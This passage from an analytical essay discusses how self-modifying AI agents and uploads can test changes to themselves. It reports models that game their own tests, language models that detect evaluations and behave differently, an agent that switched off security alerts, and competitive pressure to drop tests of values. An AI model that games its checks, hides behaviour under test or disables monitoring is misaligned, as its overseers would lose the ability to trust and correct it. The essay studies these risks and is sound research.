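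Selection can also exploit flaws in a simulation. One researcher evolved controllers to brake aircraft as they landed on a ship. The highest-scoring controllers applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's number format and was sometimes recorded as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentle braking. A real aircraft would have broken apart. The flaw had little effect on ordinary controllers, but selection favoured the rare ones that triggered it.

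Nobody even has to cheat if the agent writes its own tests. Guo and colleagues had language models write programs to play old Atari video games. Over ten rounds, the model could edit both the game-playing program and the tests that judged it, while the researchers kept a separate evaluation that the model never saw. The results for GPT-5.5 show how far the two can differ:

| Game | Random play | GPT-5.5's final program | Human player | Program's score on its own tests |
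|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 100% |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 | 14.6 | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 271.8 | 1,668.7 | 100% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 0.0 | 42,054.7 | 100% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 879.0 | 6,951.6 | 100% |

The program passed all its own tests but did worse than random play on Pong and Seaquest. Letting the model change its tests only to make them stricter did not reliably help.

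A hidden audit outside the model's control did help. It compared each new program with the current one and returned only its decision to accept or reject. If the new program was clearly worse, the system restored the old program and its tests. On Breakout, all six models that Guo and colleagues compared finished with higher average scores, and GPT-5.5's rose from 7.4 to 15.2. However, each model had only three runs, and the results varied a lot. The audit also accepts programs that are slightly worse, so over a long series of changes it could allow the gradual decline known as bio-creep.

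Lu adds that hiding a test does not keep it reliable if the agent can try repeatedly. Suppose the hidden test is one task out of 100, and the agent submits 100 variants in turn, each able to do a different one of the tasks. The first variant has a 1 per cent chance of passing. If the first 99 fail, the last is certain to pass, although it can do no more tasks than the others.

### Variants that behave differently under test

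Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Ofria wanted to study how the organisms cope with frequent mutations, separately from gains in copying speed. He therefore had the system pause at each mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

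Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying. The test therefore detected no increase in copying speed, while in the normal environment the organisms copied faster than ever.

He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This slowed the rise but didn't stop it. Organisms evolved that performed the tasks which sped up their copying only some of the time, chosen at random. If a mutant performs such a task with probability *q*, it gets through *k* independent tests undetected with probability

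(1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

When *q* is one half, a mutant passes one test half the time and all ten of ten tests about once in a thousand. More tests would therefore have caught most of these mutants, but none of the earlier ones, which recognised the test and passed every time.

Ofria eventually stopped relying on the isolated test and instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent as the organisms ran, removing any line that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

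The organisms had no intentions, so a variant can behave differently under test without any plan to deceive. Selection can produce this behavior whenever variants differ in how they respond to some sign of a trial. For the correspondence agent, that sign could be the date at the top of each old letter. An edit that made the agent more careful with letters from past years would raise its score without changing anything for customers writing today.

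Language models can also recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models sometimes reasoned about being evaluated, and that this made them less likely to misbehave covertly. Testing such a model would make it seem better behaved than it is.

Trials can also make an agent look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5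 per cent of real ones.

The study suggests that this was because many models misjudged what the test measured. Models that correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for those that guessed they should resist instructions planted by an attacker. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

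The effect of testing cancels out in a comparison only if it is equal for the incumbent and its variant, which it would not be among these six models. If the incumbent did 10.2 points worse under test and the variant 37.4 points worse, the trial would understate the variant's gain by 27.2 points. If the two drops were reversed, the trial would overstate the gain by the same amount. Forks that share one language model would probably differ less, but a change to the harness can alter how well the model detects a test, for example by giving it a longer memory of earlier tests.

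According to Infobae, OpenAI expects the problem to grow because each generation of its models is better at spotting tests. The models notice artificial data, obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response, and inconsistent replies from simulated tools. Such replies can reveal a simulation even when it is built from real, anonymised conversations.

Safety documents from late 2026 give similar evidence. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a summary of OpenAI's system card (a safety report that a developer publishes with a model), the commentator thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test-awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He adds that the earlier model was often aware of tests without mentioning it. If so, counting only explicit mentions underestimates test-awareness. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, he writes that Google's Gemini 4 Argon also showed much more awareness than its predecessor,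 but the evidence on whether this changes its behaviour is mixed. He quotes the model deciding not to tamper with a compiler, a program that translates code, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason would not apply if the model thought nobody was watching.

### Realism and containment

Each of these problems gives the agent a reason to make its trials more like real use. But a trial in which a variant can affect real people and real money is no longer a sandbox. For the correspondence agent, the choices look like this:

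| Trial | Who can respond | What a bad variant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Old letters, replies never posted | Nobody | Waste computing power |
| Customers played by a language model | The simulated customers | Waste computing power |
| Customers played by the firm's staff | People who know it is a test | Mislead or upset the staff |
| Real customers, refunds limited to £20 | Real customers | Send bad letters and lose £20 at a time |

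To find out whether a variant would misuse a customer's bank details, a tester has to show it some. Real details could let it do actual harm, but if the details are fake, it may notice that the account number doesn't work and behave well for that reason.

Containment can also fail, as it did in 2026 when agents under test reached real outside systems. After incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". An agent that has learned to expect tests may also mistake a real system for a simulated one and take less care with it.

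The agent can limit the danger by using realistic trials only where they might change its decision. Wang and colleagues' method takes scores for all the variants from simpler trials, estimates how wrong each score might be, and runs a small number of realistic tests on the variants whose results could most change the choice. In a driving simulation with eight candidate manoeuvres and four realistic tests, the method's choices fell short of the best available by an average of 0.0055 on the simulation's scale. Choosing the four tests at random and leaving the other scores uncorrected gave a shortfall of 0.0435. The method showed no clear advantage in two earlier rounds of the same simulation with fewer candidates, or in a second driving simulator. It also requires a realistic simulation, and customers are harder to simulate than traffic.

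### Gradual release

The best reply to all these objections is to stop relying on the sandbox for the final decision. An agent that runs as many instances at once can let a variant take over a small share of them, watch what happens, and extend the variant only if it does well. Kohavi's companies test changes to their websites this way. In such a trial, the customers are real, the test letters are ordinary letters, and the variant is scored on what actually happens to the people it writes to.

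Suppose the correspondence agent runs as 10,000 instances, each working for a different firm and answering 20 letters a day. The incumbent sends a letter to the wrong customer once in 10,000 letters. The variant does so once in 1,000, but the agent doesn't know this. The agent gives the variant 1 per cent of the instances, or 100 firms and 2,000 letters a day, and plans to roll back if customers report five such mistakes among the letters sent in the first ten days. Customers take a week to report a mistake.

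The variant makes two mistakes a day, so the fifth happens after about two and a half days and is reported a week later, by which time the variant has made about 19. If the agent had switched all 10,000 instances at once, the fifth mistake would have happened within 40 minutes, but the variant would have made about 1,400 by the time the reports arrived. A variant as good as the incumbent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of making five mistakes in ten days and being rolled back unnecessarily.

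The main advantage of releasing a variant to 1 per cent of users first is that it limits the damage done before anyone notices a problem. If mistakes came to light at once, the agent would do nearly as well by releasing the variant to everyone and rolling back quickly.

If the variant does well, the agent can double the variant's share of instances every ten days. Going from 1 per cent to all the instances takes seven increases, so the whole release lasts 70 days. That would catch many faults that ten days would miss, but several kinds of harm would still go undetected.

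A trial can miss rare failures. If a particular kind of mistake doesn't appear in ten days, the 20,000 letters rule out a rate above about 1 in 6,700. But some faults depend on the firm, for instance on an unusual style of invoice. For these faults, the trial contains only 100 independent cases, so up to 3 per cent of firms, or 300 of them, could still have the problem.

A small release also tests the variant in a world that has adapted to the current version. If only 100 scattered firms offer quick refunds, few customers will learn that complaining gets them one, and complaints will double only after the full release. The agent could instead give the variant to every firm in one town, where customers talk to each other, and measure the local response. But one town may be unlike the others, so the agent would need several towns to separate the variant's effect from the town's.

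Gradual release does not make slow harms appear any sooner. On the last day of a 70-day release, the oldest instance of the variant has been running for only 70 days, so harms that take longer will not have appeared. Gradual release does provide a group for later comparison if the agent keeps some of its own instances on the old version.

Finally, a variant that can tell it is on probation can behave well until the probation ends. Ofria's last fix worked because the tracking never stopped. An agent that wants the same protection has to keep monitoring the variant after full release, in a way the variant cannot influence. Such monitoring is hard to secure. Infobae recounts an incident at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts.

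All of this assumes an agent with many instances. If the correspondence agent worked for a single firm, 1 per cent of its work would be one letter every five days, or 73 a year, and a year without a mistake would only rule out error rates above 4 per cent. An upload with one job and one family can't give a changed copy 1 per cent of its life. It could let the copy replace it for a while, but its friends and colleagues would be part of an experiment they may not have agreed to, and the longer the copy stayed, the more it would lose if the upload returned.

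### An explicit allowance for mismatch

An agent that can't remove the difference between trials and real use can still allow for it. Lu gives a rule that does this with an explicit term. The agent fixes both versions and the number of trials *m* beforehand, then runs *m* paired trials on fresh cases, each giving a difference in score between −1 and 1. Let δ be the chance of error the agent will tolerate and τ the gain it requires. It adopts the variant only if

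average difference > τ + *b* + √(2 ln(1/δ) / *m*).

The last term is the margin for chance from the previous section, and *b* is the allowance for mismatch. The value of *b* must be large enough that the variant's true gain in use is never more than *b* below its average gain under trial conditions. If it is, the chance that the agent adopts a variant whose gain in use is τ or less is at most δ.

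With the allowance *b* set at 0.04, an error rate of 5 per cent and no minimum gain, 2,000 trials require an average gain of 9.5 points. The requirement falls to 5.7 points with 20,000 trials and 4.5 with 200,000. It never falls below 4 points, because more trials reduce only the margin for chance. This gives a fairly exact answer to the dispute between supporters and critics, since even unlimited trials can settle only whether a gain is larger than the allowance.

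Lu argues that the justification for *b* must come from outside the trial. His example is a measure that always gives the best possible difference, 1, when the true gain in use is −1. More trials with this measure only make the agent more confident in a false result. The right allowance is 2, the full width of the scale, and the rule then accepts nothing.

Lu says that *b* can be zero if the trials are a fair sample of real use, as in a gradual release. For the correspondence agent, a value of zero would be right for present conditions, but not for how customers will respond when every firm has the variant. Lu notes that such a response can break the guarantee even when the agent uses fresh cases.

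An agent can also work out an allowance from what its trials leave out. Suppose letters from customers who have moved house make up 2 per cent of real letters and none of the trial letters, which otherwise resemble real use. At worst, the variant scores −1 on every one of them. If *p* is the missing share and μ the average gain on the rest, the true gain is at least

(1 − *p*)μ − *p* ≥ μ − 2*p*,

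so an allowance of 2*p*, or 0.04, is enough. This works for gaps that the agent knows about. It can't put a number on a kind of letter that it has never thought of.

An agent could also set *b* from a log of every version it has used, by comparing each version's trial score with its score in use and doubling the largest error. Wang and colleagues prove that if no version's error exceeds ε, the trial's estimate of any gain is within 2ε of the truth. But the versions the agent tests next will not be a random selection. Wang and colleagues construct an example in which a trial scores a family of versions correctly except that it swaps the scores of two neighbours. With 100 versions, the average error is 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent's method of proposing changes always moves it from the better of those two versions to the worse, the trial will approve a step backwards every time.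 A method that searches for high trial scores is likely to find versions whose trial scores are too high.

The agent could instead record how far each past change fell short of its trial result. If none of 60 past changes fell short by more than *b*, the next one has less than about a 5 per cent chance of doing so, provided it resembles the others. The agent should add that 5 per cent to its error rate. This is probably the most practical way for an agent that often changes its tools to justify its allowance, but it is of little use to an upload about to alter its character for the first time. Nobody has a record of how such changes turn out, so the upload has no good reason to choose an allowance much smaller than 2. With an allowance of 2, Lu's rule would refuse the change whatever the trials showed.

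## Whether competition leaves room for careful testing

An upload that won't alter its character without good evidence may have to compete with uploads that changed theirs without any. If the change makes the others more productive, they can pay for more copies of themselves, and after a while most uploads will be their descendants. The careful upload can still score its own variants however it likes, but which kinds of mind become common depends on earnings. So the dispute over competition is about whether the agent or its rivals end up setting the scoring rule.

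### Slack

An agent with plenty of slack can survive without being maximally efficient, so it can choose variants for their patience or honesty as well as their output. An agent with no slack has to choose whichever variant earns the most, or lose its place to an agent that does.

The essay *Studies On Slack* uses imaginary animals to show that too little slack can be bad even for winning competitions. Suppose an eye needs three parts, each part makes an animal need 1 per cent more food, and no part works without the other two. If the least fit animal always dies, animals with one part never live long enough to evolve the rest, although an animal with a whole eye would beat all the others. Careful trials can be like this, since they use up the agent's resources now and benefit it later.

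In another example, a solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield once in an eon, and shielded animals need 1 per cent more energy. Unshielded animals crowd out shielded ones between flares, so the next flare kills nearly all the animals. If the extra energy use meant 1 per cent fewer offspring, the ratio of shielded to unshielded animals would halve every 69 generations. Similarly, if an agent spends resources testing for a fault that appears once in a century, rivals that skip the tests will probably replace it before the fault appears.

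No single animal can fix this by competing less. According to the essay, slack can arise where competition has two levels and the outer one sets rules for the inner one. Universities compete for reputation, so a university may benefit from giving some researchers tenure and letting them work for years without results. An agent that runs as many instances can similarly let a few of them try ideas that earn nothing for months. But the agent as a whole still has to compete, so it needs enough income to support those instances.

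### Risky changes near subsistence

Shulman expects uploads to have very little income to spare. As long as an upload can earn more than it costs to rent its computing, making another copy is profitable. The extra copies push wages down and rents up until they are equal. An upload in a perfectly competitive market then earns just enough to keep running. A lineage (an agent with its copies and descendants) that is even modestly more productive can outbid the others for hardware.

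Suppose somebody finds an alteration that makes uploads 10 per cent more productive but drives one in twenty insane. Even if the insane copies produce nothing, the lineage's average output rises by 4.5 per cent, since 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. If uploads earn little more than they need to subsist, that may be enough to price everyone else out of the market unless they adopt the alteration too. Shulman argues that competition could spread changes in this way even when they put an upload's sanity or values at risk.

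A country could ban such alterations, but he thinks the ban might be costly enough to affect international competition. He considers economies that double in size every few weeks. If two countries started with equal economies, and one doubled every four weeks while the more cautious one doubled every five, the first would be about six times as large after a year. The cautious country might then drop its rules, or the faster-growing one might disarm it.

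Competition has overridden people's preferences before. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes the spread of farming, which fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they tended to win fights over land because there were more of them. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition produces in this way and that almost no one would have chosen.

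As evidence on the other side, he points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and looser restrictions would probably help them compete. But he suspects that modern experience is misleading, because people today live far above subsistence and technology changes too fast for any one way of doing things to win out completely. Copying would especially threaten life above subsistence, because a human population takes decades to double, while uploads could double as fast as somebody could find hardware for them.

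### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two ways competition could end badly. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do it better, until nothing conscious remains. In the other, the minds stay conscious but give up humour, love, art, play and everything else that doesn't help them compete. Each step makes some agent more productive, so production could keep growing while the things people valued disappeared.

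Bostrom repeated the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of the book, says Earth could end up with an advanced civilisation and nobody there to benefit. The argument assumes that consciousness uses resources that some other design could save, and nobody knows whether it does. If a mind can't do certain kinds of work without being conscious, competition will preserve consciousness as long as that work is profitable.

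The second ending is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. An upload that enjoys an evening with friends uses computing power for something other than work. Whether competition removes that enjoyment depends on whether rested, sociable uploads work better.

### How much slack Hanson expects

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes in detail an economy of uploads, which he calls ems. He expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of computing once ems made from 1,000 people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours a day, and the market would eliminate unproductive ems and practices faster than today's does. But ems would not have to suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and he thinks most of them would feel that it is good to be an em. He compares people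 who recoil from such a future to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values.

"Within a factor of four" could mean very different amounts of spare income. In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence or only 1 per cent. The difference greatly affects how much testing an agent could afford. The table shows how long an agent would have to save all its spare income to pay for a trial of 100 copies lasting ten days each.

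| Income for every £1 of computing | Agent with one instance | Agent with 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| £1.01 | 274 years | 10 days |
| £1.50 | 5.5 years | 5 hours |
| £4.00 | 11 months | 48 minutes |

At the top of Hanson's range, even a single upload could afford a large trial every year, while at the bottom only big agents could. He expects big agents to be common, with most wages going to the 1,000 most productive *clans*, each made up of all the copies of one person. He also expects employers to want trainees whose productivity varies widely, because they can train many and copy the best. Competition would therefore reward a good deal of testing on copies, as long as the tests measured productivity.

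Hanson disagrees with Shulman about how much anyone could change an em. He assumes that brains will remain poorly understood, so nobody will be able to usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of adjustments. If so, competition can only select among minds that are still recognisably human, and Bostrom's endings are a long way off. This forecast about brain science doesn't apply to AI software agents, whose harnesses are already easy to rewrite.

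They also disagree about how large groups with shared values would become. Shulman imagines a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. People who care about their own survival would not attack, but a superorganism might, since it could replace the lost members with new copies, much as it deletes and replaces them every day. Shulman thinks such advantages would lead superorganisms to dominate unless some global authority prevented it.

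In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but says it is much less obvious how much coordination requires shared values. Even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. If the benefits of sharing values more widely outweigh the drawbacks, he thinks that implies only that the groups that share values "should be a bit larger than they are now", not that one group should cover the world.

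If Hanson is right, careful agents face less danger from fanatical armies of copies, but no group will be large enough to end the competition. Many medium-sized clans would keep competing, each under pressure to adopt whatever works for the others.

### A careful lineage against a hasty one

A simple model shows how much risk competition rewards. Suppose every commit makes a lineage 5 per cent more capable. A careful lineage tests each change for a month, so it commits once a month, with a 0.5 per cent chance that the change ruins it. A hasty lineage tests for a week and commits four times a month, and each commit ruins it with probability *p*. Averaged over many lineages of each kind, capability grows each month by a factor of

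1.05 × 0.995 = 1.0447 for the careful, and

(1.05 × (1 − *p*))<sup>4</sup> for the hasty.

The two are equal when *p* is about 3.7 per cent, so below that level haste pays, even though each hasty commit can be more than seven times as dangerous as a careful one. These are the results after a year:

| Lineage | Chance of surviving | Capability of a survivor (start = 1) | Average, counting ruined lineages as 0 |
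|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 0.5% risk per commit | 94% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Hasty, 2% risk | 38% | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| Hasty, 3.7% risk | 16% | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| Hasty, 6% risk | 5% | 10.4 | 0.5 |

An agent that wants to survive should choose careful testing in every row of the table. But if 100 careful lineages and 100 hasty ones with a 2 per cent risk start out equal, then after a year the 38 surviving hasty lineages have 70 per cent of all the capability. They would then get most of the customers and most of the future copies.

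The model probably overstates the advantage of haste because it assumes that another change worth 5 per cent is always waiting to be adopted. If each commit added only 1 per cent, haste would be an advantage only when the risk of a breakdown was below about 0.9 per cent. So breakdowns matter more as improvements get smaller.

It also understates the advantage because ruin in the model is final, while most digital agents can go back to a snapshot. If a failed commit loses the agent only the gain it would have brought, haste is worthwhile even when three-quarters of the hasty commits fail, because one success in four is still one a month. Snapshots make any single change safer for the agent, but they also remove most of the penalty for not testing.

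*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses a related choice, in which states decide whether to deploy a risky technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are highly adversarial, it may not hold back. In the model above, every lineage acts as if falling behind were intolerable, which fits Shulman's subsistence economy better than a market where a slower agent just has fewer customers.

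### Tests of values go first

The model does not represent changes in values, so a commit that leaves a lineage equally capable but less fond of its friends, or less honest with itself, counts as a success.

Suppose a lineage keeps its tests for breakdown, which take a week, and drops the tests of its values, which took the rest of the month. It then commits four times a month. Each commit carries the same 0.5 per cent risk of ruin as the careful lineage's, but also a 5 per cent chance of permanently changing its values. After a year its average capability is 8.2 times what it was at the start, compared with 1.7 times for the careful lineage, and there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one commit has changed its values. Its capability would grow just as fast if each commit had a 50 per cent chance of changing them.

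Competing agents lose out if they skip tests for breakdown, at least when the faults show up soon, but they gain an advantage by skipping tests for changed values. An agent under pressure to save time will therefore cut the tests of values first. A snapshot doesn't help if the changed agent, like Sotala's upload, doesn't want to restore it.

This applies only to values that nobody else will reward. If the correspondence agent starts lying to customers, the firm will lose them, so a competitive agent has reason to check its variants for honesty. Hanson expects the most productive ems to be conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. Shulman's superorganisms would test loyalty thoroughly, since they depend on copies that don't sell the group's secrets or multiply without permission. The values at risk are those whose loss no customer, employer or ally would notice, such as the correspondence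 agent's willingness to spend an hour with the lonely customer. An upload's love of music or of its old friends may also be at risk.

### How careful agents might keep up

In the model, the careful lineage waits for one test to end before it starts the next. A digital agent doesn't have to wait, because it can start a new month-long test on fresh forks every week. After the first month it also commits once a week, three weeks behind the hasty lineage. Those three commits amount to a capability gap of about 14 per cent, which doesn't grow. If each hasty commit carries a 2 per cent risk of ruin and each careful one 0.5 per cent, the careful lineages have more capability on average after about nine weeks.

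Under this arrangement, each change is tested on a version that lacks the three other changes still under test. Some combinations will therefore reach the working agent untested, and the risk per commit will be higher than 0.5 per cent.

Whether an agent can survive being 14 per cent behind its rivals depends on its profit margin. If it earned £1.50 for every £1 it spent on computing when it matched them, it would still earn about £1.30. If it earned £1.01, it would now earn 87p and could not cover its computing costs.

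The overlapping tests also need four times as many copies at once, which favours large agents. Four tests with 50 copies each would add 2 per cent to the computing costs of an agent with 10,000 instances but would triple those of an agent with 100. The large agent could therefore test its values more thoroughly than a small rival and still do its work at a lower unit cost. Competition would then produce fewer and larger agents, and these would be the ones with room for careful testing.

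Shulman's account includes another source of slack. A lineage with a secret, better method of education can charge more than subsistence for its work. Ordinary uploads would copy themselves until the profit was gone, but a superorganism could limit its numbers and spend the profit on more experiments or on anything else it cares about. An agent with a lead can therefore afford tests that its rivals can't, at least until someone else finds or steals the method.

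Supporters of the optimistic case also rely on snapshots. An agent could save a version of itself whose values it endorses, let later versions change their skills as fast as competition requires, and have the saved version examine them from time to time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar check for an AI system that enforces a constitution. Its operators would reload the original version to check whether later versions, which have kept learning, still follow the original goals. These checks could take little computing power, since the saved version runs only during them.

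The plan works best if skills and values are separate parts of a mind. Hanson says it is far from obvious that the values in a large mind can easily be separated from the rest of it. If a new indifference to customers made the agent faster, restoring the old attitude will make it slow again. The agent has to be willing to accept that, and by the time of the examination it may not be. Wu and colleagues' protected verification layer suggests keeping the saved version and the power to reject changes where later versions can't reach them, though a rival without such a layer would still have the extra speed.

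An agent might instead compete as hard as necessary now and pursue its values later, once it is safe from rivals. Assadi discusses this possibility for a time when defence has become much easier than attack. He compares it to hunter-gatherers on remote islands, who kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. But competition may change what the agents want in the meantime. For example, an agent that has spent a century selecting variants for output may prefer to keep working even after it is safe.

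### Coordination as a remedy

If all competitors would prefer to test carefully, but any who did so alone would fall too far behind, they could all agree to do it. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of mind succeed. Success would then depend on criteria that somebody had chosen rather than those set by competition. For example, a world authority could tax lineages that skip tests of their values until skipping them was no longer profitable.

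Shulman thinks that superorganisms could make this possible. Many copies of one trusted upload, each soon replaced by a fresh one, could staff a bureaucracy or a police force large enough to watch every resident individually. Shulman thinks a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power at the top of the world, could enforce limits on experiments with uploads or on how fast they reproduce. He adds that the same methods could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. A singleton would also have no rivals that might expose a bad scoring rule, and if its values had already changed, it would enforce the changed ones.

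His other option is a treaty between superorganisms that don't trust each other. Joint teams, with members copied from every party, would inspect everyone for violations. The inspectors would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, so that nobody could hide coded information in them. The parties would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, which would erase any secrets they had learned and make it safer to admit them.

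A treaty on self-modification might require each party to run only versions that had passed agreed tests. Inspectors could check this by comparing a running agent's files with those of the tested version. But a party could still try to weaken the tests. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for nuclear disarmament inspections that looked honest but cheated. The winner's program altered how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A party could then get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. A test of values is much harder to specify than a measurement of radiation, which would leave more room for similar cheating.

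Hanson mentions that strong global coordination could also keep wages up by restricting copying, which would give everyone slack to spend on tests or anything else. But this coordination would require strong surveillance, which he thinks is hard to manage.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence. He argues that it is hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future without at least one of them, so its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent. If each has a 50 per cent chance of being absent, given that the ones before it are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future would be at least 12.5 per cent, provided that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems.

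Coordination preserves whatever values the parties still have when they reach an agreement, so Shulman recommends choosing, testing and cultivating the first uploads for benevolence before competition has had much time to change them.

### Observations that would separate the two outcomes

The most direct way to measure whether agents can afford careful testing would be to compare their income with their computing costs. If income stays well above those costs as agents multiply, they have money to spare for testing. If it falls towards them, Shulman's argument applies, and it would then be useful to measure how agents divide their testing budgets. By his account, agents should spend less on tests of values as margins shrink, but just as much on tests for breakdown. If spending on both holds steady, or if even small agents with thin margins keep testing values, careful testing costs less than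 the model assumes.

It would also help to know whether agents that refuse profitable but poorly tested changes fall behind by a fixed amount or by more each month. A fixed gap would support the optimists, who think competition leaves room for careful testing, while a widening one would mean that these agents will eventually have to accept such changes.

Saved snapshots could show whether competition is changing agents' values as well as their skills. Researchers could wake versions of ten unrelated lineages from five years earlier and ask each to judge its present self. If agents were changing for their own reasons, the old versions' complaints would probably differ. If all ten complained of the same change, such as less interest in friends, that would suggest a common pressure. If each lineage were equally likely to gain or lose interest, all ten would move in the same direction only about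 one time in 500.

Agents might also change in the same way because they learned something true that the old versions didn't know, or because they copied a fashionable change from one another. Comparing lineages in sheltered markets with similar ones in fiercely competitive markets would help to separate these explanations from competitive pressure. If only the sheltered agents had kept their interest in their friends, the most likely reason would be that this interest put the others at a competitive disadvantage.
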